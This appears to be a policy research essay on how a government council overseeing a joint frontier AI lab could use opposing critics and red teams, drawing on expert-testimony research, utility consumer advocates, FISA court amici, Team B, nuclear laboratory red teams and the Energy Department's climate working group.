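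All three defence experts changed how jurors saw the prosecution's evidence, and the two who brought new evidence changed it most. This suggests that a critic who runs his own tests would be more persuasive than one who only points out weaknesses in the staff's tests. But the experiment varied the defence expert's reply and not the quality of the original match, so it does not show whether jurors would have resisted the defence expert when the prosecution's expert was right. In a smaller experiment with 155 mock jurors, an opposing expert increased acquittals after invalid testimony about hair comparison, while instructions from the judge had no effect. The first expert in that experiment was always wrong, so jurors who doubted every expert would have appeared to judge well.

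The effect of the fingerprint rebuttals also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. Ministers would probably differ in the same way. A critic's brief may convince a minister who mainly fears a dangerous release but seem weak to a colleague who fears losing a medical breakthrough, and neither will have learned much about the model from it.

Ministers who become sceptical of both experts will do whatever they would have done without advice, much as many listeners in the laboratory games chose the middle of the scale when two reports conflicted. If the council normally holds models back, a critic's brief will then delay safe models as readily as dangerous ones. If it normally releases them, staff who want a release may only need to prolong the argument until ministers stop listening.

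### How many experts agree

A minister who can't judge the arguments may ask how many other experts agree with each side, but Goldman warns that the numbers can mislead. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so an outsider learns no more from a hundred of them than from the guru. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

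Suppose the council starts out 50% confident that a model is safe. A tester calls safe models safe 80% of the time, but he also calls 40% of unsafe models safe. If he says this one is safe, the council should become 67% confident. His colleague then reads his report and signs it. She signs nine reports in ten whether or not they are right, so the council should stay at 67%. If she had instead run her own tests, with the same accuracy and independent errors, her agreement would raise its confidence to 80%.

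Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can have this independent value. The second expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as an experiment of her own. Or she may start from the first expert's reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and find that those objections fail. A council could therefore ask each signatory of a safety report what they had personally checked, since forty signatures from people who had relied on the same test results would be little better evidence than one.

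In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent does not hold in general. He says Goldman's formal argument for the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute affects how much a follower's agreement is worth in principle, but it matters less to a council, which would rarely know how independent its experts were.

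Goldman treats degrees and professional qualifications as another form of agreement, so they have the same weakness. Established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered its methods and accept its basic facts. Qualifications therefore don't protect against mistakes that a small field shares, and the critic would probably have the same qualifications as the staff.

A formal contest between experts creates the opposite problem, because it gives each side one voice however many experts support it. Critics of journalism call this false balance when a news report pairs one dissenter with one defender of a view that nearly all specialists share. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one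 expert on each side thought that the experts agreed less. They were also worse at telling issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided, even with the exact count in front of them.

So a council that required an opposing brief could not fully correct for false balance by printing a tally of opinion beside it. The tally might also be misleading. If people who think building frontier AI is reckless rarely join frontier labs, then a count showing 95% of a lab's staff in favour of release partly reflects who applied to work there. On Goldman's analysis, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. One outsider who had tested the model separately might deserve as much attention as the forty people who signed the staff's report.

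### What each expert stands to gain

A novice can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about his competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may come from companies choosing to study the drugs they expect to do well, but a reader who knew only who had paid for a study would still have learned something useful.

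Goldman's rule is that if one expert has a clear bias and the other has none, and nothing else separates them, the novice should trust the unbiased one. The council cannot use this rule under an arrangement that deliberately sets opposed advocates against each other, because both are biased. Ministers who know that the staff lean towards release and the critic leans against it know which way to discount each claim, but not which of the two has misread a particular test.

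A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to see. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders, because it competes for money. AI safety testers could do the same as easily as AI developers, since governments are more likely to fund testing when they believe the models are dangerous. Both the staff and the critic might then overstate what their tests can show, and the council would not notice, because the two would disagree only about the results.

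### Keeping score

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice cannot tell now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An expert whose predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out to be right must know something that others do not. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can see whether the mechanic's repair works. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others, including those they have trained.

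Jurors can seldom look up how often a witness has been right. A council would have more opportunity, because it would hear from the same staff and critics repeatedly, but frontier AI is a new field and its longest-range predictions cannot be checked yet. The events that worry governments most are also rare, so forecasts about them take a long time to test. Suppose the staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for each release, while the critic puts it at 1 in 100. If the council starts out undecided between them, ten releases without a catastrophe should make it only 52% confident that the staff are right. It would take hundreds of such releases, each of a different model, to settle the question. If the council holds a model back on the critic's advice, his forecast about that release will never be tested.

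Forecasts of common events soon after a release would show much faster which of the two is more accurate. Suppose the staff give a 20% chance that outsiders will defeat a new model's safeguards within a month, and the critic gives 60%. If outsiders succeed after three of the next five releases, a council that began equally confident in both estimates should be 87% confident that the critic's is better.

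Goldman adds that some successes are less likely than others to be lucky guesses. A doctor who picks the right medicine from thousands has shown more skill than someone who answers a yes-or-no question correctly. An expert who predicts roughly how long a safeguard will last, and what kind of attack will break it, therefore gives the council more to judge him by than one who says only that the model is safe. But his record would cover only safeguards, so the council would still have to decide how far someone who can predict next month's attacks can also judge a danger that has never occurred.

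## What happened when governments paid for an opposing advocate?

Ministers who cannot judge their experts' advice can still pay someone competent to argue against it. American lawmakers have done this in electricity price regulation, where the power company knows more than its regulator, and in a secret court that approves surveillance, where the government knows more than the judges.

An electric utility often has no competitors in its area, so a state commission decides what it may charge. In a proceeding called a rate review, the utility files its costs and asks for higher prices. The commissioners decide which costs customers should cover, how much profit the utility may earn on its shareholders' money (the allowed return on equity), and how to divide the bill between homes and businesses. The utility knows far better than the commissioners what it needs to spend, and it earns more if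 they believe it needs a lot.

Electricity prices rose steeply in the 1970s, and state politicians began to worry that the utilities had captured the commissions that regulated them. Thirty-three states had created consumer advocates by 2003. These are independent public offices that represent customers in the commissions' reviews. The governor appoints the head of the office in 15 of those states, the attorney general in seven, and others, such as a legislative committee, in the rest. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a public budget of one to two million dollars in 2009. Consumer advocates work for a salary, unlike the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, who earn a bonus when they win.

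The advocate has a right to receive everything the utility files with the commission in a rate review, and can call witnesses and appeal the commission's decision in the state courts. The commissioners cannot simply ignore the advocate, because the law requires them to base their decision on the evidence, and a court may overturn a decision they can't justify.

Ontario has no public advocate. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* describes how private consumer groups take part in hearings there and how the regulator covers their expenses and professional fees from a levy on the utilities. The utilities therefore fund these groups but do not employ them.

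In a 2006 Illinois case, for example, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an extra $337 million a year and a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, the state's consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commissioners did not adopt the Board's exact figure, but they commented on the value of its approach and allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% their own staff had recommended. The Board also disputed many of the company's expenses, and the commissioners accepted some but not all of its objections.

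### What the consumer advocates changed

To find out whether such results were typical, Fremeth and colleagues collected all 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 US electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. They mainly compared each state with itself before and after it had an advocate, because states that create one may differ from other states in many ways. They also adjusted for interest rates, fuel prices, the party in power and other influences.

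Utilities usually choose when to have a review, and can wait if they expect a hostile one. The reviews that take place in states with advocates may therefore be the ones that utilities expected to go well, which would make the advocates look weaker than they are. To correct for this, Fremeth and colleagues first estimated how likely each utility was to have a review in a given year, then took that likelihood into account when they compared returns.

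They found that commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower, against an average of 13.5% over the whole period. For the average utility in 2007, this would have reduced operating income by $7.9 million a year, or 3.7%. The average household would have saved about $6 a year.

Advocates seem to have helped households more through how commissions divided the bill between homes and businesses. Homes paid less relative to businesses in states with advocates, which saved the average household about $42 a year. But only three states created an advocate in the years that comparison covers, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about it.

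The main estimate also rests on less evidence than the 1,349 reviews suggest. Because it compares each state with itself over time, it depends on the 17 states that created their advocates in 1980 or later, and 13 of those did so by 1984. Interest rates and allowed returns began a long nationwide fall at about that time. If the adjustment for interest rates missed part of the fall, the estimate would wrongly include that part in the advocates' effect.

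As a check, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government agencies, to predict which states would have an advocate. This raised the estimated effect to 0.83 points. They reasoned that ombudsmen cannot affect returns directly because they take no part in rate reviews. But they also chose ombudsmen because states that have them probably favour consumers more, and commissioners in such states might well allow lower returns even without an advocate. An earlier working paper by Holburn and Spiller, *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, also found lower returns in states with advocates, but it comes from two of the same three economists.

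### Better information or more bargaining power

Even if advocates did lower returns, the commissioners may not have learned anything from them. Suppose investors would finance a utility for a 10% return. The utility asked for 12%, and the commissioners, who knew that utilities exaggerate, were going to allow 10%. An advocate who persuaded them to allow 9.55% would have saved customers money but made the decision worse, because the utility might then struggle to pay for new power lines. If the commissioners had believed more of the utility's case and been going to allow 10.9%, the same 0.45-point reduction would have halved their error.

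Fremeth and colleagues can't tell these two cases apart because they could not observe the return each utility actually has to pay investors. Better information should bring the allowed return closer to that figure, but they measured only whether allowed returns were lower on average.

Several findings suggest that advocates mostly gave consumers more power. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that state governments controlled by Democrats were more likely to create advocates when they were less certain of re-election. The pattern was strongest for advocates who represented only households. They conclude that legislators were protecting a group of supporters against future governments that might be less friendly. Politicians who only wanted better-informed commissioners would have had less reason to create advocates when their re-election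 was in doubt.

The shift in costs from homes to businesses also seems to reflect a change in whose interests counted more than anything new learned about electricity. Advocates usually have a duty to represent every kind of customer, but most are appointed by elected politicians, who depend on households' votes. How commissioners are chosen seems to matter even more than whether there is an advocate. Elected commissioners allowed returns about 2.6 points lower than appointed ones did, more than five times the advocates' effect. That estimate can come only from states that switched methods, so it is probably rough, but it suggests that allowed returns depend a good deal on whom the commissioners have to please.

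The Illinois case is better evidence that commissioners learn something from the advocate. They went through the disputed expenses and agreed with the advocate on only some of them, which they would have had no reason to do if they were just splitting the difference. A joint lab's council that appointed a critic would have to look for the same sign. Narrower releases alone would not show that the critic had informed the council, but he probably had if he changed its decisions far more for models that later proved dangerous than for the rest.

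Utilities also responded to advocates before any hearing began. The average chance of a utility having a review in a given year was about 28%, and it was 14 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that companies keep their costs down when they expect a challenge, which would be a gain. But the companies could also be avoiding scrutiny, since advocates can rarely force a review themselves. Similarly, if an opposing brief were required only for new models, a joint lab's staff could avoid one by presenting a new model as an update of an old one.

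Advocates can also lose influence when important decisions are made outside the hearing room. Katz and Schneider (2023) surveyed state consumer advocates, who described working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences as essential to their work. A critic who addressed the council only on the day of the vote might similarly find that the staff had settled the main questions months earlier, when they decided what to train and how to test it.

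### An outsider in a secret court

Judges normally hear both sides, but the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges, decides most surveillance applications after hearing only from the government. Inviting the target to object would make the surveillance useless. In 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act required the court to name at least five outsiders who could advise it. The Intercept (2015) reported that the first was Preston Burton, a criminal defence lawyer known for his work with accused spies.

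Such an outsider is called an amicus curiae, Latin for "friend of the court". According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, an amicus may offer arguments for protecting privacy and civil liberties, information about intelligence collection or communications technology, or other relevant help. An amicus therefore has no client and no general duty to oppose the government.

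Amici also have much weaker rights than consumer advocates. The judges choose them, decide whether a case needs one, set any fee, and need not share all the classified material with them. The government can appeal to a higher court, the Court of Review, when the judges refuse an application, but an amicus cannot appeal when they approve one.

In 2024 the two courts appointed five people a total of seven times, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The surveillance court received 352 applications that year, apart from the yearly submissions described below, and its judges considered nearly all of them without an outside critic. The court granted 267 as the government had proposed, modified 69, refused 15 in part and refused none outright.

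For most applications, the judges decide only whether there is enough evidence to monitor a particular target, and the law doesn't normally require an amicus for that. They must appoint one when they think an application involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless they find the appointment inappropriate. But judges who have heard only from the government may not notice that a question is new. A council that asked for an opposing brief only when it already doubted its staff would have a similar problem.

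In at least one case, an amicus changed the rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a separate order for each target, as long as the court approved their procedures every year. The agencies could also search this material to vet foreigners who wanted to enter the United States. According to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, an amicus warned the court that vetting risked exposing Americans' identities, and the court restricted it. The National Security Agency may now generally pass on information about an American in reply to a vetting request only if the information is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and the agency reasonably believes that it contains significant foreign intelligence.

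The post's writer thinks these limits may go too far, and wonders whether border officials should be denied the name of an American drug smuggler with links to a traveller. The writer therefore probably did not exaggerate the amicus's influence in order to praise it. A second case is weaker evidence, because the judges might have ruled the same way without an amicus. In January 2025, according to ODNI, the court appointed an amicus on new legal questions and then refused the government's application, because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place it wanted to monitor.

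### What has changed since 2024

The border case arose from a change in the law. Since April 2024, the court has had to appoint at least one amicus for its yearly review of the Section 702 procedures, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. It made no such finding in 2024. The judges therefore no longer have to identify a new legal question before hearing from an outsider.

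Not everyone thinks the 2024 law strengthened the amici. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal policy institute, said that it limited the issues they may address and weighted their selection towards former government staff. Former intelligence staff will understand the evidence sooner than most defence lawyers, but they are also more likely to share the agencies' assumptions. Outsiders can be criticised for their political ties instead. Fox News reported that Republican lawmakers called it "insane" for the court to appoint Jennifer Daskal, a lawyer with past ties to the Biden administration's Disinformation Governance Board.

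The amici may now lose their most regular work, because there will be no more yearly procedures for them to examine unless Congress restores Section 702 of FISA. The section expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance that the court approved in March can continue for up to a year from then, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November Congress had not settled whether to renew it through the annual defence bill. One bill before the U.S. Congress (2026) has a section on appointing amici and their access to information.

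An amicus works mainly from what the government and the court provide, which may not show how agents use a system in practice. From 2014, FBI agents could narrow their search results to particular people, some of them possibly Americans, with a filter that did not record each use. According to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem in August 2024 while checking an FBI field office. In February 2025 the department concluded that each use of the filter counted as a separate search, and it told the court.

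PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues instead that the agencies used such filters to escape audits and that the government is breaking the law to hide a critical court ruling. Either way, the court had been able to call on amici for nine of the ten years before anyone reported the problem, and the people who found it were reviewers checking the FBI's actual searches. A joint lab's critic could likewise miss a badly run test if he saw only the staff's written account of it.

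### British lawyers who cannot ask their clients

British courts and tribunals sometimes hear secret evidence too, for example against someone the government wants to deport as a threat to national security. The person and his own lawyers have to leave the room, but a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister whom the Attorney General appoints, stays to represent his interests. The special advocate can talk to him freely before seeing the secret evidence, but not afterwards, in case a question reveals some of it.

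Suppose secret evidence places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a day when he may have been in hospital in Cardiff. His special advocate cannot ask where he was without revealing the allegation. The advocate can still argue that an informer is unreliable, or that the government should disclose more of its case, but the man may be the only person who knows that the evidence is wrong. An American amicus cannot consult the target at all, so the judges never hear from him.

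A critic reviewing a secret AI project would have a similar problem consulting other experts. Suppose the staff conclude in a classified report that a model cannot help anyone make a certain toxin because it always fails at one step. A chemist outside the project might know an easy way around that step, but the critic could not describe the step to her without revealing what the model can do. He could ask her general questions before he read the report, as a special advocate questions the person he represents, but he wouldn't yet know which step mattered. A joint lab could give security clearances to outside chemists, biologists and security engineers in advance, so that the critic could show them the report.

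### What would carry over to classified AI work

The consumer advocates' right to see whatever the company gives the commission would be the easiest feature to copy, because it requires people with the right clearances but no publicity. At a joint lab, the right would also have to cover the test logs and a chance to run the model, because the staff choose the tests. If the council or the staff could decide case by case what the critic saw, the critic's position would be closer to that of an amicus.

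A fixed trigger would also work in a joint lab. Under the 2024 law, the court appoints an amicus for the yearly Section 702 review unless the judges find a reason not to, whereas a consumer advocate usually has to wait for the utility to file. The lab could tie the critic's work to something that staff could not easily postpone or rename, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

The pressure on commissioners to answer the advocate would be harder to reproduce. Commissioners must give reasons because a court can overturn their decisions, and governments that had set up a joint lab might not accept a court above their council. Fremeth and colleagues warn that the results for American advocates may not hold elsewhere. They note that consumer bodies in the United Kingdom have substantial resources and procedural rights, but regulators need not take account of their claims in final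 decisions. A council could promise to answer each of the critic's objections in writing, but only its own members could enforce the promise.

For the many decisions too small to justify an opposing brief, the council could borrow another rule from the surveillance court. Since 2024, the government has had to include in its applications all the potentially exculpatory information it knows of, except repetition, and officials must certify that each application is accurate and complete. An employee who deliberately misleads the court faces mandatory discipline, up to dismissal. A similar rule at a joint lab would require the staff to report every result that counted against their recommendation, though they could still avoid running tests they expected to go badly.

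A critic of classified work could not hold the press conferences that consumer advocates find useful, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether he was doing any good. In April 2026 the chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee and its senior Democrat asked the government to publish the surveillance court's latest Section 702 order within 15 days. The government had still not published it by 22 June, ten days after Section 702 had expired, so the public could not read the order while Congress was debating whether to renew the law.

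## What do official red teams find, and who listens?

Official red teams usually work inside government, and the officials who set one up decide who sits on it, what it may see and who reads its findings. A consumer advocate, by contrast, argues in a hearing, where the utility can answer and the commissioners must give reasons. The United States has used red teams to assess Soviet missiles, its own nuclear warheads and, more recently, climate science.

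### Outside hawks with the CIA's data

In the 1970s the US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly National Intelligence Estimate on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed the agencies' work, thought the estimates understated the Soviet build-up. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a rival analysis. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, held off the plan. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes him as doubting that an ad hoc group could do the work more thoroughly than the agencies. His successor, George Bush, let it go ahead in 1976.

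The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how three outside groups, known together as Team B, examined the same data as the agencies' own analysts. Two worked on technical questions, and the third studied what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. Members of the board that had demanded the exercise took an active part in choosing who sat on all three.

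Richard Pipes, a history professor at Harvard, led the group on Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, later a deputy secretary of defence, and General Daniel Graham among those who attended. According to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals*, Pipes said he and Bush had chosen people they believed were knowledgeable about weapons and politics. The Senate committee thought this choice had settled the result in advance, because the group represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, though it did not dispute the members' knowledge.

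The group concluded that the Soviet Union meant to overtake the United States in strategic arms and was building forces that could fight, survive and win a nuclear war. It accused the estimators of judging Soviet weapons by American ideas, chiefly mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack if the other could still destroy it in return. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report with approval, also mentions rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation.

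The complaint about past estimates had some basis. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B in a statement attached to the committee's report, recalled that the estimators had first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles. When the Soviets came close to that number, the estimators said they were unlikely to go far beyond it, but the Soviets went far beyond it.

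Team B's own judgements have not held up well either. *Team B* reports that after the government released most of the records, the scholar Raymond Garthoff wrote that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. The article also quotes a critic of the team's forecasts, which in 1976 described the Soviet economy as large and growing and expected military expansion at an awesome pace, though the Soviet Union no longer existed fifteen years later. Pipes defended his group in a magazine article, "Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth".

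Wallop and Garthoff could both be right, since the old estimates may have been too low and Team B's corrections too high. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who also defended the team, remarked that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans had feared but that did not exist. So the estimates had erred in both directions within a few years. Picking hawks in 1976 meant assuming that the current estimates erred in the same direction as the previous ones.

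The two technical groups did better. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take between these groups and the agencies and thought they had clearly made a constructive contribution, whereas the talks on Soviet objectives were more heated and settled less. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, since one analyst can show another that a measurement is wrong, but claims about a foreign leadership's intentions can hardly be verified.

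The way the debate was set up did not help, because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face prestigious and articulate opponents. The objectives group also spent much of its effort criticising far earlier estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

A newspaper reported in December 1976 that Team B's challenge had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee says is incorrect. The leaks reached a wider audience than the estimate did, but they were garbled and one-sided, and the evidence stayed secret. Moynihan wrote in early 1978 that Team B's view had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. Team B probably changed the public debate more than it changed the agencies' analysis, although events and other critics were pushing opinion in the same direction.

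### Critics inside the nuclear laboratories

The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992. Since then it has depended on experts to judge whether its ageing warheads would still work. Each year the heads of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, must assess the warheads they are responsible for and say whether any problem is serious enough to need a test explosion.

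The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the head of each laboratory to appoint a red team to review and challenge the laboratory's assessments. The team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved these rules to another part of the code but did not change the red teams' task.

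The GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that team members could question any laboratory employee without telling managers in advance. Some members had retired from the laboratories, which officials thought made them more independent. The teams could ask why the staff had measured one thing and not another, but they had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or gather data.

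A red team gives its findings to the head of the laboratory it has criticised, whose yearly report must include a concise summary and discussion of them. Under the current text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the secretaries of defence and energy must send that report unchanged to the president by 1 February, and the president must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If the president doesn't, the heads of the laboratories must brief the congressional defence committees themselves.

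These rules make it hard for the secretaries or the president to suppress a warning, but a laboratory's director still decides how to describe criticism of his own staff. In a message published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, its director says he signed his assessment with confidence after his red team and a team from Livermore had briefed him. The submissions to Congress exist only in classified form, so outsiders cannot compare what a red team wrote with what a director passed on, or count how often a team changed a director's mind.

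The head of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, takes advice from a separate panel made up mostly of retirees from the laboratories and the armed services. Each year the panel spends about a week hearing from everyone involved. It notes in its report where it disagrees with the laboratories, and sends the report to the commander without going through the laboratories' directors. A joint lab's council could copy this arrangement more easily than it could guarantee a fair summary from the lab's director.

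The laboratories also check each other. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a process, begun in 2008, in which Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads with their own computer models instead of only asking questions. When the two laboratories disagree, they look for the reason, and comparing their models of how plutonium behaves has settled some long-standing differences. The study also warns that staff now move between the laboratories and that officials encourage sharing computer codes, which could erode the independence that makes the comparison useful.

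The study's committee thinks this process works partly because only the director who asked for the review sees the results. No funding depends on them, so the two teams can talk openly. When the laboratories competed to design a new warhead, each team instead criticised the other's design in a large meeting that included staff from the defence department and the nuclear agency. Both designs improved, but the meeting caused a mistrust of the agency that the committee could still see in 2015.

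A council would want the lab's staff to be candid with a reviewer and the governments to hear what the reviewer found. The staff would probably admit more if the reviewer reported only to their director, but the governments would then hear only what the director chose to tell them. If the reviewer reported to the council, with a release or a budget at stake, the staff would have more reason to guard what they said.

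Some of the most useful critics were not specialists in what they reviewed. Sandia's in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The laboratories supplied these examples, and nobody can list the errors that every reviewer missed. Still, the examples support the suggestion that a joint lab should look for some of its critics outside its own field.

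### A climate panel picked to disagree

In 2025 the US Energy Department assembled a Climate Working Group and asked it for a report. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court case that followed, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the members were known for their scepticism of climate science and were asked to offer a "balanced" view and challenge the scientific consensus.

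The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already wanted to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the official determination that greenhouse gases harm people's health and welfare. Federal limits on these gases from power plants, cars and the oil and gas industry all depend on that finding. The group sent its report to the EPA in May 2025, and the agency cited it several times in its proposal for repeal (Michigan Public, 2025).

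A red team normally tests the evidence that a government is about to rely on, but the Department of Energy's climate group tested the evidence that stood in the way of what the government already wanted to do. In Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025), a department spokesperson defended the exercise as part of a "more science-based and less ideological conversation". That is a reasonable aim for a red team, because a scientific consensus can be wrong and its members may be slow to notice.

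Nobody in the group was likely to object. According to a court complaint (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025), no member agreed with the great majority of climate scientists. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the department in August 2025, arguing that it had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires openness from outside groups that advise government agencies.

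The department disbanded the group in September 2025, but the case continued. In December, after the government had stopped contesting the claim, the judge ordered it to hand over the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the department had set up the group unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the reporter Lisa Friedman that internal emails showed political appointees passing instructions to the authors. Her account comes from one side of the case, but if it is right, the department had some control over the report as well as over who wrote it.

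The judge ruled on how the department had formed the group, not on whether its science was right. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* reports that other scientists organised a review that pointed out extensive flaws in the group's report. They could do this within months because they could read the report, whereas historians had to wait years for Team B's records. When the judge ruled, the administration was still pressing ahead with the repeal despite the review and the lawsuit.

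### Who picked the team

| | Team B's group on Soviet objectives | Nuclear red teams | Climate Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Bush, Pipes and the board that doubted the estimates | The head of the laboratory under review | The Energy Department, which supported the repeal |
| Limit on the choice | None that ensured a range of views | Experts from both other laboratories must take part | None that ensured a range of views |
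| Who could answer | The agencies' analysts, in formal meetings | The laboratory's staff and its head | Outside scientists, after publication |
| Where the findings went | To the intelligence director, and through leaks to the press | To the laboratory's head, and in summary to the president and Congress | To the agency that wanted to use them |

The people who picked the first and third teams wanted a different answer. Moynihan did not think this was a problem. He argued that the board wanted to know why past estimates had been wrong, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with those estimates, and that critics will call any panel biased when they dislike its findings. Dewatripont and Tirole's model seems to support him, since each advocate in it works for only one side.

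In the model of competing advocates, an opponent works just as hard for the other side, and the decision maker favours neither. The Senate committee says that the official estimators of 1976 held a broad spectrum of views, so they were not a team of doves. Senator Gary Hart noted that more of them came from the Defense Department than from either the CIA or the State Department. He called the red-team exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

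A one-sided red team can correct a bias only if the first experts have one in the opposite direction. In the release example, suppose that the right level of release is 0.4 and that the staff, who happen to have no bias about this model, recommend that level. A critic whom ministers chose for his caution recommends 0.2. If the council splits the difference, it chooses 0.3, which is worse than the staff's advice. If the staff had been biased and recommended 0.6, splitting the difference with the same critic would have led the council to 0.4.

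The conclusion of a hand-picked team also carries little information. Suppose a council thinks there is a 50% chance that its staff have underestimated a danger. Ministers who are sure the staff have done so choose a red team that would report an underestimate 95% of the time if there was one and 85% of the time if there wasn't. If the team reports an underestimate, the council's confidence that there was one should rise only to 53%. If the team reports that the staff were right, it should fall to 25%. The team's conclusion is therefore most informative when it contradicts the ministers' view, although its evidence may be worth reading either way.

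Wallop raised a different objection. He thought it impossible to judge the quality of two rival analyses without deciding which was right, which the Senate committee had refused to do. With hindsight he has a point, because a lopsided team may still be correct. But a council has to vote before it knows the answer, and how the team was chosen is one of the few things ministers can judge for themselves at that stage.

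The nuclear laboratories have the opposite problem, since a director who picks his own critics may prefer gentle ones. The law limits this by requiring red team members from two other laboratories, which have their own designs and methods. But all three laboratories depend on the same nuclear agency for money and would suffer if Congress lost confidence in the stockpile. A joint lab might have no sister laboratory to borrow critics from, so its council would have to find them elsewhere, perhaps among outside testers of AI models.

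### Playing the critic and being one

A council could avoid choosing between camps by asking one of its own advisers to argue the other side. That adviser would be a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a view regardless of his own opinion. Management researchers have also tested dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

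In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read about a company's situation and recommended a strategy. Some received only an expert's analysis and proposals, while others also had a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry. Some saw this material in writing and others on videotape. Earlier research had produced conflicting results, according to the paper's introduction. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk look back over more than twenty years of such studies and conclude that both methods improve a group's performance compared with relying on experts without any conflict. A company's strategy rarely has one right answer, though, so better performance is harder to establish than in Boudreau and McCubbins's maths problems.

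The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether pretending to disagree works as well as disagreeing. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to three other people but written beforehand by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with her that the sum should be low. The third agreed too in some groups and argued for a high sum in others. Some participants were told that this was his real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were word for word the same.

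Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what the participants had read. With a devil's advocate, people mostly thought of further reasons for the view they already held. A sincere dissenter was more likely to make them think in new directions. If the result carries over to a council, ministers who read a compulsory opposing brief might become surer of their first opinion and believe they had given the other side a fair hearing.

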